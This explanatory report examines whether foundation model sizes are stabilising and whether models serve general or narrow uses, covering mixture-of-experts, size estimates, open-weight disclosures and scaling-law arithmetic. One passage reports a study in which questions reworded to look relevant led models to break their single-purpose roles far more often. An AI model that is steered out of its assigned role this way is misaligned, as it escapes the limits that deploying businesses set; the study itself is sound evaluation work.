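# Will foundation models settle at a stable size, and will they be used as general-purpose systems or task-specific tools?

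## What would it mean for model size and use to settle?

A foundation model is an AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt or simply instruct to do many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are foundation models, and so are many systems that generate images or predict the structure of proteins. The best known have grown enormously since 2018. It is unclear whether that growth will level off, and whether people will keep using a few general systems for all kinds of work or move most of it to many narrow tools. "Size" and "narrow" each have several meanings, so a forecast can be right under one and wrong under another.

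### From single-task models to foundation models

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Before such models, a company that wanted software to sort complaints and translate them would normally build two systems, each from its own examples. For difficult tasks, experts first had to write rules that turned raw text or images into features a learning algorithm could use. After about 2010, deep neural networks began to learn those features themselves, but each application still needed its own training, often on hand-labelled examples.

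The change came with training tasks that need no labels. Google's BERT, from 2018, learned by predicting hidden words in text, so almost any text could serve as training data. Developers could then adapt this one model to many tasks with a little extra training. With OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, users could often skip the extra training and just describe the task in a prompt.

Bommasani and colleagues rejected the name "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey that these systems are unfinished. They saw a foundation as incomplete in itself, a base on which others build many task-specific models. The name "foundation model" therefore reflects a guess about use, and the popularity of chat assistants that people use for all kinds of tasks has since put that guess in doubt.

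### How developers make and run a model

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text, and often images or sound. Text is measured in tokens, each roughly three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports pretraining two models on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens. Training runs at the leading companies last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. Researchers measure a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes.

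Post-training comes next and shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Fine-tuning trains a model further on data for a particular task or domain. For example, a hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", which passes on much of the teacher's ability with relatively little compute.

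A developer pays for training once but pays for inference, which is running the finished model, on every request. Many developers therefore overtrain, meaning that they train a smaller model on more data than would minimise the training bill, to save money on each answer. Many recent models also generate reasoning tokens, which are intermediate working produced before the visible answer. A model that produces 3,800 reasoning tokens before a 200-token answer generates twenty times as many tokens as one that gives the same answer immediately. This raises the computation per request about twentyfold without making the model any bigger.

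### Why size is more than one number

Size usually means the number of parameters, the values that a model learns during training. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Both models used every parameter to process every token, so the parameter count described both the memory a model filled and the computation it needed.

Many large models no longer use all their parameters to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has a set of parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small router. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) explains that the router scores the experts for each token, sends the token through the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. The model therefore has more total parameters than active parameters, which are the ones that process any one token.

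Suppose a model has 4 billion parameters that every token uses, plus 32 experts of 3 billion each. Its total is 4 + (32 × 3) = 100 billion parameters. If the router picks two experts per token, 4 + (2 × 3) = 10 billion parameters are active. Sparsity is the ratio of total to active parameters, here 10x. A common rule of thumb is two operations per active parameter per token, so this model needs about 20 billion operations per token, while a model of the same total size without experts would need 200 billion. All 100 billion parameters still have to stay in memory, because the next token may need different experts. *Tying the Loop* (2026) aims to reduce this memory requirement by letting layers share experts.

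The word "expert" misleadingly suggests that a mixture-of-experts model is made up of small specialists in subjects such as law or biology. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), which describes an early open model of this type, found that the choice of expert for each token seemed to follow syntax more than subject.

DeepSeek's models show how far total and active parameter counts can diverge. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active, a sparsity of about 33x. The smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion total and 13 billion active. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes V4-Flash's successor, which has 552 billion parameters in the main network and another 196 billion in a lookup memory, with 8 billion active while it processes a prompt and 16 billion while it generates text. Whether Flash got bigger depends on which count is used. The main network nearly doubled, while active parameters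 rose by about a quarter for generating text and fell by more than a third for processing prompts.

### Three readings of "stable size"

Even if everyone measures size by total parameters, a steady state, in which sizes change little from year to year, could mean different things. The largest model might have stopped growing, or the model behind the typical request might stay about the same size. Or the whole range of available sizes might stay about the same, from models that fit on a phone to models that fill racks of chips.

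These can change independently. As an example with invented figures, suppose a market has only three models at any time, none of them uses a mixture-of-experts design, and every request is the same length.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (share of requests) | 10 billion (30%) | 5 billion (35%) | 2 billion (40%) |
| Middle model (share of requests) | 100 billion (60%) | 100 billion (58%) | 100 billion (55%) |
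| Large model (share of requests) | 1,000 billion (10%) | 2,000 billion (7%) | 4,000 billion (5%) |
| Model behind the median request | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Largest size divided by smallest | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |

The largest model quadruples in size, and the range of model sizes widens twentyfold. But the median request, ranked by the size of the model that answers it, goes to a 100-billion-parameter model every year. It would be fair to say of this market either that models keep growing or that model size has settled.

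The mean changes differently from the median. Mean parameters per request rise from 163 billion to about 256 billion, and the large model's share of all computation rises from 61% to 78% even though its share of requests halves. Someone planning data centres needs to know the mean, but someone buying a tool for routine letters can ignore it.

The typical size could also rise while the largest size stayed the same. If the largest model stayed at 1,000 billion parameters and its price fell, users might switch to it from the middle model, and the typical size would rise tenfold.

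Users often cannot tell which size of model they are using. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models of different sizes with web access and other software. Such systems can use routing, which automatically sends each request to one of several models, usually based on difficulty and cost. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The largest model is not always a frontier model, but the two have long tended to coincide because of scaling laws, the measured tendency of performance to improve with size, data and training compute.

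In *AI Foundation Models* (2023), Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), expected the market to need a combination of model sizes. It left open how wide the range would be and how large the largest models might become.

### A specialised model and a general model with one job

A narrow, or specialised, model is one whose parameters a developer has trained or fine-tuned for one task or domain. *PRAGMA* (2026) describes an example from the banking company Revolut, which pretrained a family of models on customers' banking histories and then fine-tuned them for fraud detection, credit scoring and several other jobs. The models are small, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and *CADENCE* (2026) puts the training data at 24 billion events from 26 million users. *TransactionGPT* (2025) presents a similar model that Visa built for card payments, whose uses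 include flagging anomalous transactions. Both companies call their models foundation models, which is reasonable within finance, so specialisation is partly a matter of degree. But a fraud classifier cannot draft a letter of complaint, because it wasn't trained to write.

In a task-specific deployment, a company confines a model to one narrow job, whatever else the model could do. For example, a phone company might put a general assistant on its website and instruct it to answer only billing questions. A model with exactly the same parameters may write software for another of the model provider's customers. In a general-purpose deployment, the model handles whatever varied requests its users bring.

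Anthropic's guidelines for its Claude models let businesses restrict Claude to their "core use case". The guidelines also say that if a user asks a software product's customer-service assistant a general coding question, Claude can typically help, because the business would probably want that. Claude's narrow role here comes from an instruction that the model has to interpret.

Such instructions can also fail. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, 21 single-purpose roles each and asked them exam questions unrelated to those roles. On average, the models failed to refuse about 12% of these questions. Rewording the questions to look relevant raised the failure rate to about 71%. Results varied widely between models. In English, the largest Qwen model refused more than 99% of the plain off-topic questions, while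 a small Llama model refused only about a quarter. These are 2025 models, several of them tiny, and current ones may refuse more reliably. Even a model that refused every off-topic question would still have its underlying abilities.

A survey's results depend on whether it counts applications or models. If every bank and clinic ran its own task-specific assistant on one of the same three general models, researchers would find many narrow applications but only three models, all of them general-purpose.

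The choice between a general model and a specialist also affects how easily a buyer can change course. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) points out that narrowing a general model takes little work, while extending a specialist to general use is considerably harder. Specialists can also be a step in building a general model. DeepSeek trained separate V4 models for mathematics, coding and other domains, then distilled them into the single model it released.

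### Four combinations

The size of the largest model can keep growing or level off, and use can be general or narrow, which makes four broad outcomes. Narrow use includes both specialised models and general models used for a single task. A real market would be a mixture of these outcomes, but considering each one separately makes it clearer who has a stake in the answer.

If the largest models keep growing and people use them for everything, the main winners are the few companies that can afford to train them and the firms that sell them chips. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that upfront costs are very high but each extra query costs little, so the average cost per user falls as the number of users grows. Prices could therefore fall even as training costs rise. However, access would depend on a handful of suppliers, and one model could influence decisions across many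 organisations at once.

It is quite possible for models to keep growing while their uses stay narrow. The largest models might mainly help train smaller ones, or run behind thousands of single-purpose products. Their owners would still profit, as would application companies that know a particular trade, and the result might look from outside like the many narrow AI services that the researcher Eric Drexler forecast in 2019. A buyer's costs would depend on the price of the small model or single-purpose product. Risk would be hard to judge from the product alone, since a simple billing tool could have a frontier model's abilities, restricted only by a few lines of instructions.

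If model size levels off while use stays general, rivals would have a fixed size to match. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that models are heading for commodity pricing anyway, as railways and early telephone companies did, and that the lasting value will go to those who use them. The argument rests on historical analogy. A stable size would not be enough to produce commodity pricing if the leading developers stayed ahead through better data or post-training. If commodity pricing did arrive, customers would gain most, costs would be easier to predict and more people would have access to models. Those people would include criminals, and developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it.

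If model sizes level off and models are used for narrow tasks, small developers would benefit, as would firms with good private data, such as a bank with years of transactions. The CMA said in 2023 that where a job needs good but not cutting-edge performance, a smaller model lowers the barriers for suppliers and gives customers more choice. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), however, argues that in practice the pull of single "do-everything" interfaces keeps even excellent specialised models from finding customers. An organisation's costs would depend heavily on how many separate models it has to maintain.

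Risk would depend on what those models have in common. An updated version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in August 2026. The count doesn't measure how much those derivatives are used. Still, Bommasani and colleagues warned that adapted models inherit the flaws of the model they are built on, so thousands of apparently independent tools could share the same fault.

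## How large are today's models, and have they stopped growing?

Between 2018 and 2023, OpenAI's largest models grew about 15,000-fold, from 117 million parameters to an estimated 1.8 trillion. Leading models then shrank for a year or two. The largest are now growing again, though more slowly than in the early years. The evidence is firm for open-weight models, because their developers publish the sizes. It is weaker for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep the sizes of their leading models secret.

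### From GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra

The table marks each figure as disclosed by the developer, estimated by outsiders or only rumoured.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | Disclosed |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Estimated |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 200 billion | Estimated from speed and price |
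| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 400 billion | Estimated from speed and price |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | – | Undisclosed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 trillion | Estimated from factual recall |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 1.5 to 9.7 trillion | Estimated from factual recall |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 3.5 trillion | Estimated from factual recall |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 10 trillion | Rumoured |

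Leading models first began to shrink after GPT-4, but the change took a while to notice because nobody announced it. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were several times smaller than GPT-4. Had the earlier trend continued, leading models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Open-weight models gave more direct evidence of the change. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both beat the original GPT-4 on a broad index of benchmarks. Developers had strong reasons to shrink their models, chiefly a surge in demand that made cheap inference more valuable. Erdil thought the shrinkage probably wouldn't continue.

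OpenAI tried a much larger pretraining run with GPT-4.5. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says the result was widely seen as disappointing, partly because a smaller Anthropic model seemed better at coding. For GPT-5, OpenAI then did more post-training on a smaller model. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that this made GPT-5 the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary because post-training could not keep growing that fast for long. Scaling it up had taken little extra compute only because it started from such a small share of the total.

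Models seem to have grown again in 2026 after the dip, although their developers have said little about size. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives no parameter count, but it says that larger models are often slower to serve and that GPT-5.5 nevertheless matches the speed of GPT-5.4. The same month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which leaked material had described as part of a new tier, larger than its Opus models. Claude Fable 5, released in June, belongs to the same class. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model partly to "big bets across pre-training" but also gives no size.

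The figure of 10 trillion parameters for Astra comes from accounts on X. 凤凰网's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, repeated it a month before the launch, along with a claim that the model would appear in August, but it appeared in September. The wrong date doesn't disprove the figure, but OpenAI has published nothing that confirms it.

The evidence on training compute is better. In December 2026 Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, put Astra at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the highest estimate for any model. This fits Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5. It is also slightly ahead of the schedule suggested by Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who had told Transformer that a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations was unlikely before 2027. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest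 leading ones, have no compute figure, so another company may have used more.

It is tempting to work out Astra's size from this estimate, but the answer depends on how much data OpenAI used. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, three times as many as running the model. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, pretraining on 33 trillion tokens comes to:

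6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a hundredth of the estimate for Astra. The estimate would imply about 1.6 trillion active parameters if OpenAI trained Astra on 100 trillion tokens, but only about 310 billion if it used 500 trillion. Reinforcement learning makes the calculation even rougher, because much of its compute is used to generate attempts at tasks, and generating a token takes fewer operations than training on one.

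### Estimating size from speed and price

Outsiders therefore need other ways to estimate the size of a closed model, such as looking at how fast it runs and what it costs. To generate a token, chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them, so a larger model is usually slower and more expensive on the same hardware.

Erdil applied this reasoning to GPT-4o. In late 2024 OpenAI served it at 100 to 150 tokens per second for each user and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, down from $60 for the original GPT-4. Erdil used an Epoch AI model of serving costs to calculate how fast and how cheaply Nvidia H200 chips, at $3 an hour each, could run GPT-4 and hypothetical smaller versions of it. A version about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 best matched GPT-4o's speed and price, allowing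 for some profit. One-eighth of 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion, which Erdil rounded to about 200 billion, but warned that the true figure could easily be half or double that.

A model's price is evidence of its size. Ignoring revenue from input tokens, a chip that costs $3 an hour must generate 300,000 output tokens an hour to break even at $10 per million, but only 50,000 at $60 per million. A company that charges $10 without losing money must therefore be running a model that generates tokens quickly.

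However, the method depends on guesses about profit margins and hardware. It is also a better guide to active parameters than to total parameters. Erdil compared GPT-4o with shrunken copies of GPT-4, which treats the two models as similarly sparse. If GPT-4o used a smaller fraction of its parameters for each token, it could have more than 200 billion parameters in total.

GPT-5.5 shows how estimating a model's size from its speed can fail. OpenAI says it designed the model together with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, which link 72 chips in a rack, and had to rethink its serving system to match GPT-5.4's speed. One software change made token generation more than 20% faster. An outsider who saw the two models running at the same speed might have concluded they were the same size.

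Prices have climbed back towards GPT-4's $60 per million output tokens. GPT-5.5 launched at $30, and OpenAI charges $50 for Astra. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the chip performance a dollar buys has risen 49% a year since 2023, or about fourfold between the launches of GPT-4 and Astra. If OpenAI's profit margin had stayed the same, Astra's price would pay for roughly three times as much computation per token as GPT-4 needed. This is a very rough guide to Astra's active parameters, and OpenAI may be charging more because the model is better.

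### Estimating size from obscure facts

A second method estimates a model's size from what it knows rather than from prices. A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but to know the year a little-known museum opened, it must have stored that year in its parameters. Experiments suggest that language models can store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more of these obscure facts probably has more parameters.

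Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, turned this idea into a test of 1,400 questions. They fall into seven tiers of 200, from questions that almost any model can answer to questions that none of six reference models could. Many of the harder questions ask for the founding years of obscure institutions. Others name a computer scientist and ask for that person's research area and supporting evidence, such as a paper title.

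To convert scores into sizes, Li tested open-weight models with known parameter counts and fitted a line:

A = α × log₁₀(N) + β

Here A is a model's average score across the tiers, N is its total number of parameters, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the data. Each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of points to the score. For a closed model, Li measured A and solved for N:

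N = 10^((A − β) / α)

The first version of the study used 89 open-weight models and estimated GPT-5.5's size at about 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread quickly on social media.

Two other researchers then reran the code and found a serious problem with the scoring. Li had deducted points for wrong answers, so a model could score below zero on a hard tier. The code raised every negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This helped small models most, because they tend to guess wrongly on hard questions. It narrowed the gap between small and large models and made the fitted line too flat, so a given lead in score implied too large a lead in size. With negative scores raised to zero, a ten-point lead implied about 4.8 times as many parameters. Without that change, and with faulty questions removed, the same lead implied about 2.3 times as many.

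The two researchers also removed 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including some about researchers who share a name. With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They presented this figure to show that reasonable changes to the method could change the estimate several-fold, not as the model's true size.

Li has since revised the study. The new version doesn't deduct points for wrong answers, so the floor no longer matters, and it drops 89 faulty questions. Using 93 open-weight models, Li now estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Removing the faulty questions changed the estimates for leading models by less than 5%, which suggests that the scoring rule was the main problem. The ranges from the replication and the revision overlap between 1.5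 and 8.3 trillion. GPT-5.5 probably has more than a trillion parameters, but the estimates seem too uncertain to choose a single number.

The revised method works fairly well on models whose sizes are public. When Li left out each open-weight model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. But some errors were large. The method estimated 18 billion parameters for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, and about 490 billion for Nemotron-70B, seven times its real size.

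The sizes of closed models are also harder to estimate because some of them refuse to answer when they are unsure, which lowers their scores and makes them look smaller. Li's estimates for successive versions of Claude Opus, without reasoning, rise from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 1.3 trillion for 4.6, then fall to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li doesn't believe the later models shrank, since they refused far more often. The estimates for cautious models are therefore lower limits, and that probably applies to some extent to the 3.5 trillion estimate for Claude Fable 5.

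The second difficulty is that only two of the open-weight models used to fit the line had more than about a trillion parameters, so estimates above that size rely on extending the line past most of the data. Adding the larger open-weight models released since July 2026 to the fit could help.

We can compare the two methods on older models. GPT-4 scored 68.6% on Li's test and GPT-4o scored 65.4%, which correspond to about 620 billion and 390 billion parameters on Li's fitted line. GPT-4 is therefore only 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o by Li's method, but about eight times as large by Erdil's. Part of the gap may arise because Erdil's method relies on speed and price, which depend heavily on active parameters, while Li's relies on factual recall, which Li found total parameters predict better. Each estimate is also uncertain enough that chance could explain much of the difference.

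Comparisons between models from the same company are probably more reliable than estimates of absolute size, provided the models refuse about equally often. GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 scored between 68% and 72%, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Li interprets the jump as a real increase in size, which fits OpenAI's remarks about the effort needed to keep GPT-5.5 fast.

### What developers of open-weight models disclose

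Nobody has to estimate the sizes of open-weight models. The largest ones now come from Chinese companies, and they have grown quickly.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18x |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31x |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (preview) | Spring 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33x |
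| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27x |
| Qwen3.8 | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 25x |

DeepSeek's models stayed the same size through several updates. The company lists V3.2, the last version before V4, at 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many total parameters but only about a third more active ones, so most of the added parameters are inactive for any given token. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* reports that the general release of V4-Pro in August was slightly larger than the preview, at 1.7 trillion parameters.

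Moonshot AI, by contrast, made its Kimi models larger. K3 came about a year after K2 and has 2.8 times as many total parameters and more than three times as many active parameters. The K2 figures are from CGTN's *China's Moonshot AI launches 1T-parameter model, open-sourced at release* (2025), and the K3 figures are from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot describes K3 as the first open model in the three-trillion-parameter class.

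Some of the apparent growth in Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, comes from a decision to publish a kind of model that already existed. The largest model in the Qwen3.5 release of February 2026 had 397 billion parameters, and in August Qwen released one with 2.4 trillion, about six times as many. Qwen says the August model was the first it had opened from its top "Max" line. Li estimated that one of the earlier, closed Max models, Qwen3.7 Max, had about 890 billion parameters.

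Based on these disclosures, the largest model in the world has at least 2.8 trillion parameters as of December 2026. A closed model may well exceed that figure.

### Why one analysis found almost no growth

By contrast, the market research firm Omdia found in *AI Model Trends Spring 2026* that the parameter counts of frontier models had grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after increasing more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021, according to the Cyprus Mail. Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell linked much of the slowdown to AI agents, which increasingly rely on software tools for their performance.

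Growth of 5% a year amounts to 28% over five years. Starting from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, that would produce a model of only 223 billion in 2026, about a seventh the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro. Omdia's figure therefore cannot describe growth from GPT-3 to the largest models of 2026. It would make sense if the starting point were much larger than GPT-3, or if the figure described a typical leading model instead of the largest one.

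There were much larger models in 2021. Google's Switch Transformer, an experimental mixture-of-experts model, had 1.6 trillion parameters. Starting from there, 5% a year leads to about 2 trillion in 2026, which is close to the sizes of the largest open-weight models. The growth rate depends heavily on this kind of choice:

| From | To | Growth per year | Quality of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
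| GPT-3 (2020), 175 billion | Kimi K3 (2026), 2.8 trillion | 57% | Both disclosed |
| Switch Transformer (2021), 1.6 trillion | Kimi K3 (2026), 2.8 trillion | 11% | Both disclosed |
| GPT-4 (2023), 1.8 trillion | Kimi K3 (2026), 2.8 trillion | 14% | First estimated, second disclosed |
| GPT-4 (2023), 1.8 trillion | GPT-6 Astra (2026), 10 trillion | 63% | First estimated, second rumoured |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024), 671 billion | DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026), 1.6 trillion | About 90% | Both disclosed |
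| Kimi K2 (2025), 1 trillion | Kimi K3 (2026), 2.8 trillion | About 170% | Both disclosed |

The first two rows end at the same model and start less than a year apart, yet one growth rate is five times the other. Their starting points aren't really comparable, because GPT-3 used all its parameters for every token, whereas Switch Transformer was extremely sparse. Each of the last two rows follows a single company over a short period with one big jump, and the next jump may be smaller or take longer.

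Omdia's analysis dates from spring 2026, before Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 and GPT-6 Astra. At that point, Kimi K2 was still smaller than Switch Transformer had been in 2021, and GPT-4o and its contemporaries had lowered the typical size of leading models. Omdia was probably right that parameter growth had slowed sharply since GPT-3, but its 5% figure is a poor guide to growth since mid-2026.

Training compute has grown far faster than model size. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which comes to a factor of about 3,000 over five years. This growth does not show that models are getting larger, because developers can spend extra compute on more data or longer post-training without changing the model's size. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 33 trillion, about 110 times as many.

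The models trained with the most compute have not always been the best. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Some larger runs, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat them. Growth in training compute is therefore slower when measured across the best models than across the largest.

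### Has size settled under any of the three readings?

The largest models have not settled at a stable size. The size of the largest open-weight model in the table above rose from 671 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters in 19 months, and factual recall, training compute and prices all suggest that the leading closed models have grown too. But models are growing much more slowly than they did from 2018 to 2020. Kimi K3 is only about 1.6 times the estimated size of GPT-4, which came out more than three years earlier. Even if Astra has 10 trillion parameters, it is less than six times as large as GPT-4, while GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2.

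Much less is known about the size of the model that handles a typical request. The major providers don't publish how their traffic divides between large and small models, and a company's flagship may handle only a minority of it. The best clue in the size record is that OpenAI's main model seems to have shrunk with GPT-4o and grown again by GPT-5.5. If many users took whichever model OpenAI offered as standard, the typical size would have fallen and then risen with it, rather than settling. But cheaper models and automatic routing could have kept many users on smaller models throughout.

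The largest models have grown, while some familiar smaller sizes have stayed. Qwen offered a 27-billion-parameter model in both its Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 generations, even as its largest open model grew from 397 billion parameters to 2.4 trillion. Whether the range of sizes has narrowed or widened depends on which models count as small. Omdia found that models of 7 to 14 billion parameters were increasingly replacing models of around 100 million as the usual "small" ones. By that standard, small models have grown about a hundredfold, more than the largest models have grown since GPT-3, and the range has narrowed. But the models in Li's test started at 135 million parameters, so tiny models were still available, and the range has widened if they are included.

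## What model size gives a required quality most cheaply?

A developer can often reach the same quality with a large model trained on less data or a smaller one trained on more. The smaller model is cheaper to run, so the best choice depends largely on how much people will use it. Scaling laws quantify this trade-off and help explain why leading models shrank after GPT-4 and why that shrinkage was unlikely to last.

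### The scaling law

Researchers usually measure the quality of pretraining by its loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. The most widely used formula for it comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

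Comparing costs also requires an estimate of how much computation a model takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the usual rules of thumb that training takes about 6ND operations and serving takes about 2N per token, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters. These estimates leave out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, and this omission matters more for long texts.

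### Why two teams recommended different sizes

Kaplan and Hoffmann both asked how to divide a fixed amount of training compute, C, between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much data. Many developers roughly followed it. GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG varied threefold in size, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

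Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that model size and training data should each grow roughly as the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times as large and train on about 3.2 times as much data. They tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, while Chinchilla had 70 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and was much cheaper to run.

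Hoffmann's team attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step and normally falls during training. Kaplan's team used the same learning rate schedule for every run, so results taken partway through a run made short training look worse than it was. Most of Kaplan's models were also very small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) retested Hoffmann's guidance and found it robust.

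The original constants in Hoffmann's formula were less reliable. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both Chinchilla's design and Hoffmann's other two methods, while the refitted constants implied about 20. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early.

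### Counting the cost of use

Chinchilla's recipe minimises training compute and leaves out the compute used to serve the model afterwards. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) instead fixes the loss and finds the model with the lowest total compute, 6ND + 2NS, where S is the number of tokens it will serve over its lifetime. The paper calculates that, for 10 trillion tokens served, a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data would match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model with 28% less total compute. The calculation uses Hoffmann's original constants, so the exact figures are doubtful.

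We can work through a similar example with Besiroglu's constants, which are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Halving the model multiplies the size term by 2^0.3478, or about 1.27, which raises it to 0.1037. To keep the same loss, the data term has to fall to 0.05297:

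D = (2085.43 / 0.05297)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 3.65 trillion tokens

The smaller model needs 2.6 times as much training data. Training it takes about 7.66 × 10²³ operations instead of 5.88 × 10²³, an increase of 30%. But it saves 2 × 35 billion = 70 billion operations on every token served, so the savings offset the extra 1.78 × 10²³ training operations after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A service handling 10 billion tokens a day would take about eight months to serve that many.

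The 35-billion-parameter model can break even without requiring the least total computation. This table uses the same constants to compare five models with equal loss. The last four columns give the total computation for training and serving, in units of 10²⁴ operations.

| Parameters | Training tokens | No use | 2.5 trillion served | 10 trillion served | 100 trillion served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
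| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.59 | 0.94 | 1.99 | 14.59 |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 0.62 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 10.62 |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.47 | 7.77 |
| 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.67 | 6.17 |
| 20 billion | 16.2 trillion | 1.95 | 2.05 | 2.35 | 5.95 |

At the break-even point, a 50-billion-parameter model would be cheaper than either of the two we compared. Of the five models, the 35-billion-parameter one is the cheapest at 10 trillion served tokens, and the 20-billion-parameter one is the cheapest at 100 trillion. Below about 11 billion parameters, the size term alone exceeds the allowance for extra loss, so according to the formula no amount of data would be enough to reach the required quality.

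The results are sensitive to the constants. With Hoffmann's original, unrounded constants, the half-size model would need only 2.57 trillion tokens and would use about 8% less training compute than the larger model, because those constants imply that the larger model was already above the compute-optimal size.

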